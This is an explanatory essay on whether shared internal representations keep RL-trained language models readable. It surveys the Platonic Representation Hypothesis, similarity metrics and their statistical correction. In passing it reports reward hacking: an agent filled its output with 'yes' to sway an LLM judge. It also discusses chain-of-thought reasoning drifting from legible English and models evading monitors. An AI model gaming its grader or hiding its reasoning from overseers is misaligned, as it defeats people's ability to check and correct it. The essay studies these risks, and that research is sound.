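# Do convergent representations keep AI systems trained by reinforcement learning readable?

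## What is being claimed, and what is the worry about reinforcement learning?

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to encode the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers have studied it mostly in image-processing networks and in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It matters for AI safety because people who oversee a model would like to read its internal workings as well as its answers. That would be easier if all capable models represented the world in roughly the same way, and easier still if they represented it much as humans do. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. Some observers expect this to push models toward representations that nobody can read. Others doubt it, because they think only a few representations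 work well enough for a capable model to use.

### Representations

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. No programmer decides what these numbers stand for. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) defines a representation as a function f that assigns to each input x a vector f(x) of n numbers, and researchers commonly call the vector a representation too. The vectors for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a wolf lie close together if the network treats the animals as alike.

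Researchers have worked out what some directions and units in the activations of image classifiers stand for. A direction or unit that responds to one identifiable thing is called a feature. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* gives the usual examples, which are edges, shapes and whole objects, as well as wheels and dog heads in a network called Inception. It adds that researchers had at that time done less to understand networks trained by reinforcement learning.

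Comparing two networks number by number is pointless, since the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. Huh and colleagues compare patterns of similarity instead. For each network they compute K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, the inner product of the vectors for two inputs, over many pairs of inputs. Two networks have high representational alignment when the pairs that come out as similar in one also come out as similar in the other. (This use of "alignment" has no connection with the more familiar one in AI safety, which concerns whether a model's aims match human values.)

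### Three training signals

Developers train a language model in stages that give it feedback on different things. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so each token of human writing supplies a small correction. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly and does little else. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that a base model might respond to a request for work by inventing further requirements for the project, since the document could well continue that way.

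Supervised fine-tuning still gives the model a training signal at every token, but the model now learns to imitate a smaller set of answers that developers want it to give.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. A state s is the situation the agent is in, and an action a is something it can do there. The reward R(s, a) is a number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each possible action. The value V^π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π, and Q^π(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows π.

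When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward may be zero at every token until the last, when an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a half-finished solution is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly. An older survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends the formalism for problems in which reward comes late, and this is an extreme case because the checker may give only one score for thousands of tokens.

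This kind of training, which scores only the result, is called outcome-based reinforcement learning. Earlier training rewarded a chatbot for answers that human raters preferred. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, observes that under the earlier practice nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged, which is not true of outcome-based training.

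### What "drift" can mean

Representational drift is a change in a network's representations during further training, away from forms it shared with other models or with people. Legibility is how well a person with the available tools can tell from the activations what the network represents. Discussions of drift tend to conflate several things that can happen separately.

A model's representations can drift away from those of other models. Researchers can check for this directly by measuring representational alignment before and after training, which requires no theory of human concepts.

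It can also drift away from human concepts. Two models might both learn to sort chess positions by a property that no player has noticed. They would still be well aligned with each other, so a score that compares only models would not detect the drift.

A model can also change in ways that make present tools less able to read it. It might still have an ordinary concept, such as debt, but represent it across its activations in a way that current methods fail to detect. The model would be less legible even though it had the same concepts as before, and a better tool could restore that legibility.

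The term "legibility" also applies to text. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call that text legible if a human can follow the reasoning. They separately define coverage as whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They had a language model grade several frontier models of the time on both measures, and the scores were high. They warn that the method measures default behaviour and does not replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its overseers. High scores also do not show whether the activations are readable, because a model can write clear sentences while part of the computation happens elsewhere in the network.

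### The worry

Korbak and colleagues describe pure outcome-based training as rewarding a model for correct outputs however it arrives at them, so the only pressure on its reasoning is to help produce a correct answer. They are writing about the chain of thought, but they compare it to activations because training supervises neither directly and shapes both through their contribution to the final score. They fear that much more training of this kind could move the written reasoning away from legible language, and they cite earlier experiments in which language models fine-tuned on outcome rewards drifted from legible English.

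Extending the worry to activations takes one more step, because pretraining does not penalise unreadable activations either. It does train the model to match human writing at every token, and a model can hardly predict what people will write about grief or chemistry without representing the distinctions that people draw in those subjects. Outcome-based reward depends less on matching human writing. Two models that give correct answers equally often earn the same reward, even if one uses textbook concepts and the other uses a private shorthand or a set of tricks for one type of problem. If the shorthand takes less computation, or the tricks succeed slightly more often, training will tend to favour them.

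A model may also earn reward by learning a shortcut instead of the task. A shortcut is a cue or rule that scores well in training but does not track the structure the task was meant to teach. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer JDP on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple example from JDP's experience training agents. Another language model judged an agent's work by answering yes-or-no questions. The agent at first used the word "yes" only occasionally, but it learned to fill its output with the word, which made the judge more likely to answer "yes" too. The representations that support such a policy need not contain much information about the world.

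### The reply

The reply relies on an argument by Huh and colleagues that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, because each added task rules some out. This is one of their arguments for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the argument is right, a model that performs well across a wide enough range of real tasks must use one of a small number of representations, however it was trained. Reinforcement learning could then improve a model's skills or change what it does, but could not move its representations far from the common form without reducing its reward.

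That argument is strong where its premise holds, but Huh and colleagues restrict it to systems optimised for many tasks. For a special purpose, they say, there may be shortcuts, or "effective representations detached from reality", and these may even be more efficient. It is hard to say whether current reinforcement learning covers enough tasks for the argument to apply. A developer may train on an enormous number of mathematics and programming problems, but these are many tasks of rather few kinds. The argument also concerns competence, whereas training selects for score, and the agent that wrote "yes" scored well without being competent.

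There is little direct evidence on this point either. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have examined the hypothesis in static images and text, but have largely not explored it in networks that model how a situation changes when an agent acts.

How far the reply succeeds depends on what models are supposed to converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two readings. On the modest reading, models approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. On the stronger reading, they recover the structure of reality itself, and the paper finds the case for this incomplete. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), defend a claim weaker than either, that networks come to agree only on which inputs are neighbours. The modest reading supports less confidence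 about reinforcement learning than about pretraining, because an agent's actions help determine what it observes. Base models from different companies learn from much the same text, but two agents with different policies may be modelling different data.

None of these versions mentions people, so the reply also has to rely on something like the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. It holds that the world has compact summaries that many kinds of mind, including human ones, will learn. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the opposing view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to be alien to us and lethal.

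### The exchange over "Varieties of Doom"

*Varieties of Doom* and the comments beneath it contain a short version of the dispute. JDP argues against Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds, in which two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. JDP says that models above a certain scale learn similar features, and that researchers can now translate between different models' internal representations without matched examples. In JDP's account, models share their representations but differ in their output heads, the final layers that turn a representation into an answer for a particular task. This would explain why engineers could adapt older image networks to new tasks by retraining only the head.

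JDP does not claim that convergence makes AI safe. He grants in the essay that models with the same picture of the world could pursue any number of goals, and adds in the comments that naive reinforcement learning with a neural network as judge will "definitely get bad results". So even complete convergence would help only with reading a model and would not determine its goals.

One commenter disputes that the shared features are human ones, citing adversarial examples, in which faint patterns of noise make a classifier mistake an apple for a dog although a person sees no difference. JDP had cited training methods that reduce the problem and make the remaining errors look sensible to people. The commenter replies that ordinary vision models overlap only partly with human perception, that a little optimisation pressure exposes the differences, and that the same attacks work on many different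 models. On this view, human-like representations emerge only under an extra condition, such as forcing the network to recognise an object consistently at several levels of blur. Adversarial examples do show that models can share features with one another that they do not share with people, but the parallel with reinforcement learning is loose, since an attacker optimises the image and training optimises the network.

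Another commenter accepts that present language models converge but doubts that this will last. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own randomly sampled attempts, so its early habits affect what it learns later. The commenter argues that this makes the process more self-reinforcing than pretraining and more likely to settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, and that it "doesn't have quite the same convergence properties". The commenter concludes that as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of computing power, people should become less confident that convergence will hold for later, more general systems. Someone replying agrees and recalls that the company xAI said in a presentation that its model Grok 4 had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

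The comment correctly identifies a difference in the data, but it does not show that this difference affects the representations. Two training runs can settle on different strategies for a game while both networks encode the board in the same way. A remark elsewhere in the thread suggests a similar outcome, because developers build the model of the world first and add the policy much later "as a thin patch" on top. Its writer says this arrangement has lasted so far but is not guaranteed to continue. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much adding the policy changes the underlying model, and whether more training increases that change, both of which could be measured.

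A commenter in the thread also quotes a post on X by "roon", a developer at OpenAI, claiming that a model's personality varies between training runs on identical data. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's personality can't be recreated* reports the same remarks, but neither the comment nor the article gives a measurement. The commenter has heard that other capabilities vary too. Even if all of this is accurate, personality shows up in outputs, and JDP's account of shared representations with different heads allows for such variation. The commenter's stronger objection is that the translation result came from models with under a billion parameters, trained with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation than frontier systems. The translated vectors matched their targets with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.92, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and the commenter suspects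 that a good deal was lost in translation.

### What the reply has to establish

The argument that a model trained by reinforcement learning stays readable because networks converge on similar representations depends on several claims, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next.

1. Separately trained networks converge to a substantial degree, and the similarity is more than a product of the way researchers measure it.
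2. The cause lies in the world and in the variety of tasks. If the cause were instead that developers use similar designs and similar text, it would have no hold on an agent that learns from its own attempts.
3. The representations that networks share correspond to concepts that people have or could learn.
4. People can find those concepts in the activations with tools that exist.
5. Earning reward requires those same representations, because the tasks are varied enough and the scoring hard enough to cheat that private codes and shortcuts do worse.
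6. Where reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, it leaves most of the shared representations in place. If this is true, the reply can survive a failure of the fifth claim, since a narrow task may preserve representations that it could never have produced.
7. The representations stay in place as developers put more computation into reward and the tasks grow longer.

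## Why would different networks come to represent the world alike?

Networks that separate teams train on different data might come to represent the world alike because all the data come from the same world. Huh and colleagues base the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on this idea. They imagine a sequence of events, called Z, that no network observes directly. A photograph is one record of an event and a caption is another. A network trained on photographs and one trained on captions both learn regularities that originate in Z, so their representations should grow more alike as each network improves. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The shadows correspond to the training data.

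The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that all networks that perform well represent the world in much the same way, which earlier researchers called the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The second is that this shared representation is a statistical model of the reality behind the data, meaning that it represents how probable different combinations of events are. The first claim could be true and the second false, for instance if networks resembled each other only because their designers had similar habits. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the representations are converging to. Huh and colleagues presented their work as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, and much of it is argument and survey.

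### Scoring the likeness of two networks

Huh and colleagues compute a table of inner products for each network, called its kernel. Rotating all of a network's vectors together changes the vectors but leaves the kernel the same. In their course notes *Universality*, Yao and Feucht (2024) stress that the hypothesis is therefore about similarities and does not predict that the vectors themselves converge. They contrast it with research on "Rosetta neurons", single units in different vision models that respond to the same patterns.

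The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares two kernels. For each input i, let S_f(i) be the k other inputs that network f places closest to it, and let S_g(i) be the k that network g places closest. The score for that input is

m(i) = |S_f(i) ∩ S_g(i)| / k,

the share of neighbours on which the networks agree. Averaging over all inputs gives a score between 0 and 1 for the pair of networks. If k is 10 and two networks agree on three of the ten pictures closest to a picture of a harbour, the harbour contributes 0.3. Some agreement will occur by luck. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, two networks that had nothing in common would be expected to score about 0.01.

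The same score can compare a vision model with a language model, using pictures with matching captions. The vision model receives each picture, the language model receives its caption, and the score shows whether pictures that are neighbours in the vision model have captions that are neighbours in the language model.

This score leaves out the order of the neighbours and everything outside the closest k. Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), a stricter and more common measure that compares every pair of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. They argue that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. The trend between language and vision models became clearer as they reduced k, so their evidence is mainly about local similarity. Two networks could place the same animals closest to a wolf and still differ in how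 they place animals in general relative to vehicles.

### The pressure from many tasks

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could produce convergence. The first, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that each added task rules out some representations, as does each training example. On this view, a language model is under strong pressure to converge even though it has only one formal objective, because predicting text well involves many different tasks.

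They trace the idea to the contravariance principle of the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why networks trained only to label photographs turned out to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so fewer systems can do the harder task. In their example, very many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. If a monkey's brain can also recognise objects in natural scenes, a network that can sort the photographs is more likely to resemble it.

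Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology and call the research strategy they base on it a heuristic. They expect two solutions to a task to be similar only in ways that matter for the task, and they do not claim that any task has a unique solution.

The tautology is about the number of solutions, and concluding that they are similar requires a further assumption. When a set shrinks, the largest difference between two members cannot grow, but the typical difference can. Suppose 100 networks solve an easy task and 98 of them are nearly identical. If a harder task rules out those 98, the remaining two may have little in common. Finding out whether additional tasks make networks more similar in practice therefore requires an experiment, and *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that Huh and colleagues did not run one.

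*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) examines how training tasks shape a model's representations, using a small artificial world made of the map coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park trained small language models on up to seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or saying whether two line segments cross. The models saw only an arbitrary code for each city and the right answers, never the coordinates. Models trained on a single task learned it well but arranged the cities internally in very different ways. For example, the distance task produced thread-like structures, while a task about angles produced something closer to a flat map. Even two models trained on the same single task from different random starting points often differed considerably.

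Training on two or three tasks made the models' representations much more alike than training on one. Park compared models that had no task in common, to rule out similarity from learning the same task, and found an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers. The models trained on one task were also accurate, so a difference in competence does not explain the result. The exception was the crossing task, which models could learn alongside any other task but not alone, and Park left it out of the averages. A model trained on all seven tasks represented the cities in a recognisable world map.

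Park describes this as partial evidence, because all the models had the same architecture. The tasks were also unusually closely related, because all their answers depend on the same two coordinates per city. The later layers gained little from a third task, which suggests that the number of tasks may matter less than whether they all depend on the same underlying structure. The experiment therefore supports convergence well among models whose tasks all depend on one shared structure, but less well where a set of tasks involves only some parts of the world.

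Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units, m, that a given layer must use for the network to perform the task to a set accuracy. Suppose two networks can do the task, and in each of two successive layers, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations exactly into the other's. One theorem shows that at least m units in the earlier layer then match single units in the other network, apart from scale. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task needs 700 of them, at least 70 per cent will match. The proof relies on the units being nonlinear. For example, a common type of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, which puts a kink in the network's response that a linear map cannot remove.

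In another theorem, Yamins and Nayebi start from agreement between networks at the final layer and derive agreement at each earlier layer in turn. The theorem requires that no layer have redundant units, and it allows exceptions that are vanishingly rare among networks with randomly chosen weights. Training does not choose weights at random, so it could favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to think it does, but they leave this open, along with how close real networks come to having no redundancy.

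They also distinguish their results from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis concerns networks that learned different tasks in the same world. They expect much less similarity in the Platonic case, and say the support for the hypothesis is mostly empirical so far.

### The pressures from size and simplicity

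Huh and colleagues propose capacity as the second pressure. If there is a best representation for some objective, a small network may be unable to express it, and different small networks will fall short in different ways. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, even if their architectures differ.

Greater capacity alone could just as easily make networks less alike, because a larger network has more ways to compute the same answers. Cao and Yamins recommend networks only just large enough for the task, since a tight limit on size is itself a constraint. Huh and colleagues recognise that a model with billions of parameters might learn something needlessly complicated and unlike any other model. Their answer is the third pressure, simplicity bias, and the capacity argument depends on it. They hold that deep networks tend toward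 simple fits to the data, and that larger networks do so more strongly. Some of this bias comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, and some seems to come from the networks themselves.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analyse a simple case that shows how much such a bias can contribute to convergence. Their networks are linear, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. If a layer's output is multiplied by any invertible matrix T and the next layer undoes this with T⁻¹, the representation between the two layers changes but the network's answers stay the same. Nearly all of the networks that fit the data perfectly therefore have representations that do not match one another. Adding more tasks cannot remove this variety, because tasks constrain only the answers.

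In their model the training procedure removes it. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Earlier work showed that this is approximately the same as minimising

E[ℓ] + η E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where ℓ is the error on one example, ∇ℓ is its gradient (how the error changes as each weight changes) and η is the size of the training steps. The extra term favours solutions with small gradients. Ziyin and Chuang prove that among the networks with the lowest possible error, those that also minimise the extra term all have the same kernel, up to a scale factor, in every layer. This holds for networks of different widths and depths that see differently transformed versions of the same data.

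They conclude that none of the previously suggested mechanisms causes convergence in this model, although the training procedure has a built-in preference that seems closely related to simplicity bias. Their proof is also fragile. It requires the noise in the training answers to be independent of the inputs, and a companion paper, *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), proves that adding weight decay leads to representations that are not universal. This counts against Huh and colleagues' inclusion of weight decay among the possible causes of convergence. Real networks are not linear, so the proof settles little about them directly, but it shows that two equally competent networks need not have similar representations unless something besides competence favors similarity.

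### What the networks would converge on

Huh and colleagues give one precise candidate for the shared representation and prove that certain contrastive learners reach it. A contrastive learner learns to tell positive pairs (two observations that occurred close together in time) from negative pairs (two observations drawn independently). It gives each observation a vector and is trained to make the inner product of two vectors indicate whether the pair is positive.

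Let P(x, y) be the probability that x and y turn up together as a positive pair, and let P(x) and P(y) be their separate frequencies. Independent draws produce the pair with probability P(x)P(y). If a fraction p of the training pairs are positive, the odds that a given pair is positive are

pP(x, y) / [(1 − p)P(x)P(y)].

The best possible learner outputs the logarithm of these odds, so its inner products satisfy

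⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ = log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] + log [p / (1 − p)].

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of x and y. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The other term is the same for every pair, so the learner ends with a kernel in which similarity equals PMI plus a constant.

Now suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one picture and that different events always produce different pictures. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, so the PMI of the pictures equals the PMI of the events. The same is true of captions if they are also one-to-one with events. A contrastive learner that has seen only pictures and one that has seen only captions will then arrive at the same kernel, up to a constant.

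Suppose, for example, that a world contains four things, a, b, c and d, each with a frequency of 0.25. If they were independent, any two would occur together with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Suppose instead that a occurs with a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.11, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03, respectively. The others follow the same pattern, so each thing occurs most often with itself, and c and d occur together as often as a and b do. The PMI of a with itself is then log(0.11/0.0625), or 0.57 in natural logarithms.

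| Pair | Probability of occurring together | PMI | PMI if captions merge c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and a | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| a and b | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| a and c | 0.04 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| a and d | 0.03 | −0.73 | −0.58 |

A learner can reproduce the PMI column with three numbers for each thing:

- a = (0.68, 0.43, 0.20)
- b = (0.68, −0.43, −0.20)
- c = (−0.68, 0.43, −0.20)
- d = (−0.68, −0.43, 0.20)

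Apart from rounding, the inner product of any two of these vectors is the pair's PMI plus 0.13. The first number in each vector separates a and b from c and d. Another learner might use quite different numbers, but its inner products would follow the same table.

The constant is necessary because some tables of similarities do not correspond to any set of vectors. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is smooth enough, meaning roughly that different things have similar PMI values with one another and each thing occurs with itself often enough. They admit that this condition is somewhat strict, and it is stricter than necessary. It requires the PMI of any two different things to be zero or less, but the example works even though a and b have a PMI of 0.11.

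Suppose that captions use one word for both c and d. The merged category has a frequency of 0.5 and occurs with a with probability 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so its PMI with a is log(0.07/0.125) = −0.58. The learner trained on captions has only this value, while the learner trained on pictures still has two, −0.45 and −0.73. More captions or a larger network will not recover the difference, because the captions do not contain it.

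The neighbour score may not reveal the loss. With k = 1, the two learners in this example score a perfect 1, because a and b remain each other's nearest neighbours and so do c and d. With k = 2, the average falls to 0.75 if ties break at random. Two networks can therefore score high with a small k even if one has lost distinctions that the other still makes.

Huh and colleagues tested the PMI account on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, then arranged the colours so that pairs with high PMI lay close together. They also arranged 20 colour words by the distances between their vectors in two language models, one contrastive and one trained to predict missing words. All three arrangements roughly matched the colour space that engineers use to represent how people perceive colour differences. This is encouraging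 because the proof doesn't cover the model trained to predict missing words. But colour is a favourable case, since few subjects have such a simple structure or appear so directly and so often in both photographs and text.

### What the experiments found

Researchers saw signs of convergence well before the hypothesis had a name. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one vision network to the last layers of another through a simple trained layer. The combined network worked well even when one half had been trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

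In their own first experiment, Huh and colleagues measured how many of 19 varied image-classification tasks each of 78 existing vision models could solve. A model counted as solving a task if a simple classifier on top of its representation reached at least 80 per cent of the best accuracy that any of the 78 achieved. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and computed the neighbour score within each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs. The more tasks the models in a group solved, the more similar their representations were.

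This is a correlation among models that other people had built, so competence may not be the cause, because strong models often also share architectures and training data. The collection was also fairly uniform, since 60 of the 78 models were ResNets trained with contrastive methods. These are close to the learners in the proof, so the experiment is a reasonable test of the theory but less informative about other kinds of training.

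The result with language models is harder to explain by shared design, because these models had learned from text and most of the vision models had learned only from images. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare three families of language model, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, with vision models of various sizes. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, and the relation was nearly linear. According to Yao and Feucht, the BLOOM model with 0.56 billion parameters scored lowest against the vision model DINOv2, and the LLaMA model with 65 billion scored highest.

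The highest score was only 0.16, which means that a language model and a vision model agreed on an average of 1.6 neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best match, which raises the score even for unrelated networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* has since applied statistical corrections to results of this kind. The trend with capability is the stronger part of the finding because it fits the claim that networks are converging, but with scores this low, the models in the experiment were still far from the end point.

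Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths, and found that the longer versions produced more agreement between language and vision models. This fits the idea that agreement is low partly because captions omit distinctions visible in the pictures. Language models that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

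CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with their captions, agreed more closely with language models than the other vision models did, unsurprisingly, since its training included language. But after developers trained CLIP further to sort ImageNet pictures into categories, its agreement with the language models fell. This is the result in the paper most relevant to the worry about drift, because it shows a broadly trained model moving away from a shared representation as it learned a narrower task. The parallel with reinforcement learning is limited, since the further training used labelled examples and CLIP had more agreement with language to lose than other vision models did.

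Park's artificial world also shows that further training won't necessarily use a shared representation. Park took the model that knew all seven tasks, which had one map for all its cities, and introduced 100 invented cities in the Atlantic through examples of a single task, mixed with some of the original data. When that task was measuring distance, the model could use the new cities for little besides distances, but when it involved angles, the model could use them in all the tasks.

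### Where the argument stops applying

Huh and colleagues set out several limits to their hypothesis. One is that their proof holds only when observations correspond one-to-one with events, which real observations seldom do. For example, a caption cannot fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to show in a photograph. For such cases they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the convergence of two networks is limited by the information their inputs share and by each network's capacity.

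They also say that not all fields show the same convergence. Robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world, which they attribute partly to expensive, slow hardware that limits the amount and variety of data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* investigates a related question, whether training networks to predict the results of actions consistently makes their representations more alike.

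Some of the convergence might come from the habits of AI researchers, who often try to build systems that reason as people do and favour designs that run well on the available chips. Systems built this way could resemble both people and one another even if quite different kinds of intelligence were possible. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they all use models from the same research community.

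The exception for special-purpose systems matters most for reinforcement learning. Huh and colleagues suggest that a system that predicts protein structure and a car that keeps to its lane may have little in common. They expect shortcuts to become more relevant if energy or computing power runs short.

The proof covers contrastive learners, not systems that maximise reward. A contrastive learner reaches its best possible score only when its inner products equal PMI plus a constant, so the objective fixes the kernel. Maximising reward does not fix the kernel in this way, because reward depends only on the agent's behaviour. In the world of a, b, c and d, an agent rewarded for telling the pair a and b from the pair c and d could treat c and d as identical even though it saw both clearly. The captions left that distinction out, whereas the agent would lose it because its task did not require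 it. An agent that also learned contrastively would converge on the PMI of the situations that its own policy produces.

The other theorems do not establish convergence under reinforcement learning. Ziyin and Chuang assume that both networks learn to give the same correct answers to the same underlying data. In their layer-by-layer theorem, Yamins and Nayebi assume that the two networks already agree at the final layer, but two agents can earn equal rewards by behaving differently. The multitask argument is therefore the main reason to expect convergence under reinforcement learning.

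## How much convergence remains after the measurements are corrected?

Two networks with nothing in common can get a high similarity score, and the score tends to be higher for large networks than for small ones. The main evidence for convergence is that scores rise as models become larger and more capable, so some of the rise could come from the measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to the networks' width and depth and propose a correction. The correction removes most of the trend from global measures of similarity, but the trend remains in the neighbour score. Later papers from 2026 disagree about what this result implies.

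### How size inflates a score

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the global measure that Huh and colleagues tried first, compares the two networks' tables of inner products, computed after subtracting each network's average vector. For two such tables K_A and K_B,

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖).

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator divides out their overall size. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale.

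One can also get the numerator by measuring how each dimension of one network varies with each dimension of the other, and adding up the squares. Suppose two unrelated networks each have d independent dimensions with variance 1. Any two dimensions will still vary together slightly by luck, and over n inputs the square of this chance covariance averages 1/(n − 1). Squares cannot cancel out, so the d² pairs of dimensions contribute about d²/n. Each network compared with itself gives d variances of about 1 plus the same chance terms, or d + d²/n. The expected CKA is therefore roughly

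(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, the expected raw CKA between unrelated networks is 0.09 if they are 100 dimensions wide, 0.5 if they are 1,024 wide and 0.8 if they are 4,096 wide. Gröger and colleagues also prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed and width keeps growing, raw CKA approaches 1 whatever the true similarity is.

The chance level of the neighbour score, by contrast, doesn't depend on width. If two networks are unrelated, each in effect picks an input's k neighbours at random from the other n − 1 inputs. They share k²/(n − 1) neighbours on average, and dividing by k gives a chance score of k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The highest score in the original experiments, 0.16, is about 16 times that.

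Depth inflates both measures when researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. With more pairs, the highest chance score rises further above the average chance score, but the gap grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Deep networks also tend to be wide, so both width and depth inflate their CKA scores.

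### The correction

The remedy, null calibration, estimates what a given pair of networks would score if their representations had no relation to each other:

1. Match each picture with its own caption and compute whatever summary the study reports, such as the highest score over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the same summary again. The networks keep their width, depth and internal geometry, but the correspondence between them is gone.
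3. Repeat this several hundred times and set a threshold τ that about 5 per cent of the results exceed.
4. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below the threshold.

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. The second step has to repeat the search over layers, because some inflation remained when Gröger and colleagues instead corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

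*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes another reason why wide networks score higher. They can fit more directions that are nearly perpendicular, so their features interfere less and their representations may really be more alike. This could well be true, but it is not a strong objection to the correction, because the correction shuffles the networks' actual representations, and networks that are really alike should still score higher than the shuffled versions.

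### Neighbours but not distances

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures, the same number as in the original experiments. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
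| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Capability accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in linear CKA before the correction and 20 per cent after it, so the trend on this measure became much weaker. All 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on the global measures. The correction therefore doesn't undermine the finding that global similarity exists, but it weakens the claim that this similarity grows as models improve.

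Another test used a version of CKA that counts only inputs that lie very close together. Raw scores were near 1, but after calibration they fell to about zero, and for most pairs of models the similarity was indistinguishable from chance. The same inputs were neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours differed. The paper therefore proposes the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on the same local neighbourhood relationships. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because networks with the same geometry have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold.

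### How near the neighbours are

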